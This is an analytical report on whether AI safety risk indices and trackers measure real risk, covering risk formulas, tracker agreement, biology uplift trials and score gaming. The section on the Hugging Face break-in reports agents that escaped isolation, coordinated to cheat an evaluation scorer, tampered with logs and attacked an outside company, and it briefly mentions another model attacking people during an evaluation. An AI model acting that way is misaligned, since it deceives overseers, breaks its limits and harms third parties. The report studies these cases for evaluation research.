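DeepSeek's method also shares a weakness with the cumulative maximum. ChinaTechNews reports that the company will decide on open release by comparing each candidate with the strongest downloadable model of the time and with leading closed models. The comparison with downloadable models is sensible, because releasing another equally strong model adds little to what an attacker can already get. But this baseline can only rise. If every developer released models slightly stronger than the current best and judged each step to be small, total risk could grow severalfold without any single release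 looking like a large increase.

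## Whether the scores track real risk

The increases that Concordia AI reported in 2025 and 2026 were in test results. Risk, in the technical sense, is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, summed over all the ways the harm could happen. Test results inform only part of that calculation.

### What test scores omit

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many extra successful attacks of some kind a new model will cause in a year. A simple estimate is

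extra attacks = *N* × *u* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *s* × (1 − *d*)

where

- *N* is the number of people who set out to do this harm
- *u* is the share of them who can reach the model and choose to use it
- *q*₁ is their chance of getting through a difficult step with the model's help, and *q*₀ their chance without it
- *s* is the chance that they manage all the other steps
- *d* is the chance that society's defences stop the attack.

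Multiplying the result by the average damage of a successful attack gives the added risk.

Benchmarks provide some information about *q*₁ and very little about the other terms. In a hypothetical example, 100 people attempt an attack each year and 20% of them use the model, which raises their chance of completing the difficult step from 10% to 30%. They complete the other steps one time in 50, and defences stop nine attacks in ten. The model adds 0.008 successful attacks a year, or one every 125 years. If 1,000 people made an attempt instead of 100, it would add one every 12 or 13 years with the same benchmark scores.

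The baseline *q*₀ is easy to overlook. A model that explains a technique well adds little risk if people can already use a search engine or download an equally good model. A plain refusal rate also leaves out severity, since it gives a question about poisoning one person the same weight as a question about killing thousands.

Estimating loss-of-control risk requires different inputs, because loss of control can happen without an attacker. An analyst would want to know how many agents a company runs, what systems they can reach and how closely anyone monitors them. Testers outside the company usually don't have this information.

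Publishers mostly describe their indices as measures of how models perform on tests. Gray Swan calls its tracker "a public record of how frontier AI models behave on safety tests", and the Center for AI Safety says its Risk Index shows how models perform on six tests for high-risk behaviour. Concordia AI, however, says its platform assesses misuse and loss-of-control risks. It also announced a sharp rise in risks in its first report, although it had measured a rise in indices. None of the three gives the probability or amount of damage that a score corresponds to.

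UK AISI is more explicit about the limits of RepliBench, its test of the skills an AI model would need to copy itself. It warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate or would try to. In late 2025 the best models did well at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. An average over all the steps would therefore have made them look closer to replicating than they were.

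### Whether the trackers agree

If two trackers measure the same danger, they should put the same models in roughly the same order. The usual measure of this is Spearman's rank correlation,

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*D*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of models and *D* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 when the orders match, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Gray Swan's 54 models in biology almost certainly overlap with those on Concordia AI's platform, so someone with both sets of results could calculate it. The correlation for any single domain remains unconfirmed.

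The published findings allow a rougher comparison, mostly between developers.

| Tracker and measure | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI, 2025, Risk Index | GPT and Claude | Grok in loss of control, Hunyuan in biology |
| AI Dashboard, late 2025, six behaviours | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, in ninth place |
| FAR.AI, 2026, cost of a jailbreak | GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
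| Gray Swan, late 2026, cheating | OpenAI and Anthropic models | Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash |

FAR.AI's results and Gray Swan's cheating test both separate OpenAI and Anthropic from xAI and Google. If the second test's top two among these four companies were random, they would match the first test's top two one time in six, so a single match could easily be luck. The more limited results from the other two trackers fit the same pattern, which makes luck less likely.

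The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears from the table, though, because the trackers share some tests. For example, the AI Dashboard and Concordia AI's first report both used the honesty test MASK, so a flaw in MASK would affect both in the same way.

Agreement about developers also doesn't guarantee agreement about models, since one developer's models can differ widely, as Anthropic's did on Gray Swan's cheating test.

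Some disagreement between trackers is reasonable. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models and deployments. The safeguards also change. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* treats day-to-day changes in a model's score as evidence that developers are modifying its safeguards. Two trackers that test the same product a week apart could therefore publish different scores that are both correct.

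The trackers' disagreement about biology would be more worrying if they had tested the same model version on the same day against the same sort of attacker. Nobody appears to have run such a test, which would cost little compared with building another benchmark.

### Whether they add anything to general capability

An index would be redundant if it only measured how capable each model is. The 2024 study *Safetywashing* introduced a way to check for this. It combined many ordinary benchmarks into one capability score per model, weighting them to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, then correlated that score with results on each safety benchmark. The models it tested are long out of date, so the method matters more today than the individual correlations.

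The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, is now the natural measure of general capability to compare risk scores against. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that the two models were roughly tied at the top of the index, but Fable cheated about five times as often as Astra on Gray Swan's cheating test. That gap may be partly due to chance. But the AI Dashboard's launch ranking, in which the most capable model came ninth on risk, also suggests that measures of behaviour contain information that a general capability score lacks.

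Concordia AI's Risk Index is harder to judge because half of it is a capability score. How much it adds to a capability ranking probably differs by domain. In biology, the 2025 models ranged from refusing under 20% of SOSBench's harmful requests to refusing over 80%. The share they answered varied more than fourfold, enough to make a risk ranking differ substantially from a capability ranking. In chemistry, capability hardly varied, so differences in the index must have come mainly from safety. Cyber offence had no refusal test of its own among the main findings, and its index probably follows general capability most closely.

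A publisher could settle this by fitting a line that predicts the Risk Index from the Epoch score. The variation left over would combine what the index adds with measurement error. Whether version 2.0 of Concordia AI's platform would pass this check is unconfirmed. The trend over time needs the same check, because scores that rise while every model is getting better at everything may be weak evidence of danger in particular.

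If models that write better software also write better exploits, a hacking test should correlate with a coding test, so a high correlation would not make the capability half wrong. Separate hacking tests are still worth running because there are exceptions such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A general index could easily miss the effect of removing hacking material from that model's training data.

A low correlation with general capability does not show that a score measures risk, because random numbers would also be uncorrelated with capability. To show that a score tracks danger, researchers must compare it with something outside the tests.

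### Help in the laboratory

Biology has the best outside evidence. By early 2025, models were beating specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post from METR (2026). After that result, the researcher who wrote the post helped test whether such skill would help a beginner in a real laboratory. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind held in person.

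The team recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants had eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing virus.

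In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes, the results were consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

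The smaller measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. Among participants who completed the study, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, against 63% of the others. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40. But with five tasks, the chance of at least one such fluke is roughly one in nine if the tasks are independent, and dropouts can make randomly chosen groups unequal.

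AI helped novices much more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The study's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds. In many cases the novices with AI matched or beat human experts. AI failed to raise scores only on a long virology exercise in which both groups received the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 0.58 on it, and the group with AI scored 0.53. The researchers suspect that handing out the paper removed the need to search the literature. If so, much of AI's benefit on the other tasks came from finding the right source.

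A high biology score predicts help with written problems much better than it predicts success in the laboratory. Epoch AI raised this concern about the public biology benchmarks. All of them saturated quickly, including those designed to test practical skills, but they leave out so much of real laboratory work that the implications for risk are unclear.

The common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by doing the work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) identify another cause: the models often gave wrong advice. They and a colleague found this when they reviewed the participants' conversations with the models for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model got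 both right.

This finding counts against the 2025 scores, because models that outscored experts on test questions were giving novices bad advice in practice. It also makes the trial a poor guide to late 2026, since the advice has become more accurate. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the remaining barrier is also weak, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. SecureBio, which works on biological safeguards, published both pieces, so a replication by a group without that focus would be useful, and a new trial with 2026 models would be more convincing still.

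Such a trial should also be designed differently if it is meant to check an index. The 2025 trial compared people who had AI with people who didn't, and the AI group could use models from three companies, so it could not show whether models with higher scores help more, as an index implies. Giving separate groups a strong and a weak model would test this directly, but finding a moderate difference would take many more than 153 people. People with some training should also have their own group, since they may gain more from good advice than complete beginners do.

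### The break-in at Hugging Face

If the indices track risk, models with high scores should account for more of the recorded harm. In the best-documented incident so far, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But less than a year earlier, Concordia AI had rated the risk from OpenAI's GPT family as low and steady in all four domains, including loss of control.

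METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face. It involved agents from a group of roughly 1,200 that had got round their isolation through an unsanctioned message board (METR, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, summarises what followed between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task in the ExploitGym evaluation. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The attack grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it.

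There are good reasons not to treat this as a simple failure of the index. Concordia AI had tested earlier GPT models through public access, and the 2025 scores were not predictions about OpenAI's internal evaluations. The GPT family also had a low risk index largely because its models refused users' harmful requests. In a hacking evaluation, the developer asks the model to hack, so refusals offer little protection. *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* (O'Brien, 2026) argues that the recent breakouts show flaws in how companies run evaluations, not that models have gone rogue.

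O'Brien is right that better isolation would probably have prevented the break-in, but the agents themselves looked for a way out, shared it and attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. For several days they were nearly out of their operators' control. An index with a loss-of-control domain should give some warning of such behaviour, wherever it happens.

A test of one agent at a time was unlikely to give that warning. Gray Swan's lowest cheating rate, from a later OpenAI model, is 0.8% of runs. At that rate, about ten of 1,200 independent agents would cheat, and the chance that none would is less than one in 10,000. If the agents can talk to each other, one that discovers a way to cheat can tell the rest. A rate that looks excellent for a single assistant can therefore be far too high for a large team, and neither Concordia AI's index nor Gray Swan's tracker adjusts for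 the number of agents.

Less than six weeks before the incident began, Concordia AI published a headline warning that loss-of-control safety was stagnating. It was warning about the whole field, not OpenAI specifically, so the headline would have looked right whichever company had the next accident.

One incident can't show whether low scores are generally misleading. Anthropic, the other developer that Concordia AI rated as low risk, had a similar case in the same month, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a British government evaluation. But the known cases come disproportionately from companies that run many tests and let outsiders examine the results. A company that tests less would have fewer incidents to report, even if its models were more dangerous.

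The break-in only slightly weakens the index as a guide to public products, but it is a strong reason not to take a low loss-of-control score as reassurance about what a company's strongest agents will do inside its own systems. Even before the break-in, an honesty test given to a public model was weak evidence about how those agents would behave.

### The case for an imperfect index

An index has the advantage of speed over better evidence. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, when newer models were already in use. An index publisher can score a model within days or weeks of its release. If a new model's biology score jumps while its refusals get worse, that is a reason to look more closely at the model before anyone has measured its effect on novices.

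Comparisons between models are also sturdier than statements about absolute risk. Two models released in the same month face the same would-be attackers and the same defences, so *N*, *s* and *d* in the earlier formula cancel out. The ratio of their added risks is

[*u*_A × (*q*_A − *q*₀)] / [*u*_B × (*q*_B − *q*₀)]

where *q*_A and *q*_B are the chances of getting through the difficult step with each model's help. An index still has to cope with differences in access and with the baseline. If people succeed 10% of the time without AI, 20% with model B and 30% with model A, A's success rate is one and a half times as high as B's, but A adds twice as much risk if equally many people use the two models. Even so, a comparison needs far less guesswork than an estimate of how many attacks will happen.

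The third argument for an index is that publicity puts pressure on developers with poor results. The evidence is mixed and comes partly from company scorecards. Axios reports that Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 scorecard with only a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. DeepSeek got a failing grade, and by November it had commissioned Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro. Supporters of public scoring hope for this kind of response, though the grade may not have influenced DeepSeek's decision.

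The same scorecard found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Public grades did not prevent this. A poor score probably influences a company most if it wants cautious customers or foreign regulators to trust it, and much less if it competes mainly on capability.

### False precision and training to the test

A score with a decimal point suggests more precision than anyone's knowledge supports. Many of the omitted factors are uncertain by an order of magnitude or more, and even the ranking of two models can depend on the weights and the formula.

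The bigger danger is that developers will improve the score without reducing the risk. When a measure becomes a target, people find ways to meet it that defeat its purpose, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A two-part risk index is unusual because developers can also game it by making a model look incapable, whereas most benchmarks reward them for making it look capable.

Suppose a model scores 80 on capability and 60 on safety, so that its index under simple multiplication is 32. The developer trains it to refuse anything that resembles a public benchmark question. It now refuses half of the capability questions it used to get right, so its capability score falls to 40, while its safety score rises to 80. The index falls to 8, but a user who phrases a harmful request differently from the benchmarks gets the same help as before. Developers could produce this result unintentionally by training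 on prompts like those in the public tests.

Testers can look for this, as Concordia AI did in its DeepSeek study. It checked for leaked benchmark questions and audited the logs for refusals on capability tasks and for solutions the test designers had not intended. It found that the model had some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, but few runs contained an actual shortcut. Such audits take time, and it is unconfirmed whether the platform's regular reports include them for every model.

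The ExploitGym case shows that models can also game a test without their developer's help. If the agents had fooled the scoring program and nobody had noticed, OpenAI would have credited them with a level of exploit-writing skill they had not demonstrated. The results would also have omitted the true finding, that hundreds of agents would cooperate to deceive a scorer. As agents improve, publishers will have to spend more of their effort reading transcripts, and an index that reports only final scores will become easier to fool.

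Keeping test items private and changing them makes an index harder to game, but also makes it less open and its scores harder to compare. A publisher might reasonably use a stable public set to track the trend and a changing private set to check whether the trend is real.

### Models that estimate probabilities and losses

An analyst building a probabilistic risk model starts from the harm and writes out the steps that lead from a hazard to a disaster. The analyst then estimates the probability of each step, assigns losses to the outcomes and carries the uncertainty through to the final estimate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic study of this kind for reactors in 1975. The method suits reactors because engineers have failure records for pumps and valves. It is harder to apply to AI, where attackers adapt, models change every few months and there are hardly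 any disasters to learn from.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that a threshold based on likelihood and severity measures risk directly but is hard for companies to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain. Developers have mostly settled on asking whether a model would substantially help a non-expert. Laboratory trials come closer to measuring this than benchmarks do.

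The methods are still unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews five research traditions, compares two leading approaches, and draws on a workshop of 22 experts to set out an agenda of open questions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sets out open problems for risk management as a whole and deliberately proposes no solutions.

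Forecasts can supply some of the missing probabilities. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be twice as high if a future laboratory trial showed a fivefold improvement for novices with AI. They evidently thought that the omitted factors would offset much of the effect. The 2025 trial gave no sign of an effect this large from mid-2025 models, since its upper limit was 2.62.

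If those forecasters are right, even a perfect measure of how much models help with laboratory work would overstate the growth in risk. A rise in a Risk Index is an even less direct measure of that growth, because nobody has established how many index points correspond to a given improvement in laboratory work.

Rare events barely test forecasts. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, a forecaster who put the chance at 0.3% will have given the actual outcome a probability of 99.7%, and one who said 3% will have given it 97%. The two forecasts would score almost equally well, even though one put the risk ten times higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's automated dashboard partly gets around this by asking its AI forecasters how the risks would change if capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected. The answers show which developments the forecasters consider important, but they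 are still opinions about events that nobody has observed.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Even a dollar estimate with a wide margin of error would be useful, because the analyst would have to state who gets hurt, how badly and how often. The estimates would probably be rougher than those for terrorism, where insurers can study past attacks and the buildings they insure.

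| Decision | Index of test scores | Model of probabilities and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two models to deploy | Useful if the tests match the intended use | Rarely detailed enough |
| Which new model to examine first | Well suited, because scores arrive quickly | Too slow |
| Which safeguard a developer should fix | Useful if the separate test results are public | Useful for showing which fix would reduce harm most |
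| How much to spend on vaccines or network defence | No basis for an amount | Well suited, with wide margins |
| What to charge for insurance | No basis for a price | Necessary |
| Whether to release a model's weights | One input, ideally from tests on modified weights | Needed to weigh the harm against what is already available |

The two can also be used in sequence. A jump in a model's biology index could trigger a laboratory trial, which would measure the difference between *q*₁ and *q*₀ that the index cannot. A risk model could then combine that difference with estimates of how many people might try, what else they would need and how well the defences would hold. Because trials would be slow and expensive, the index would be useful for identifying the few models that need one.
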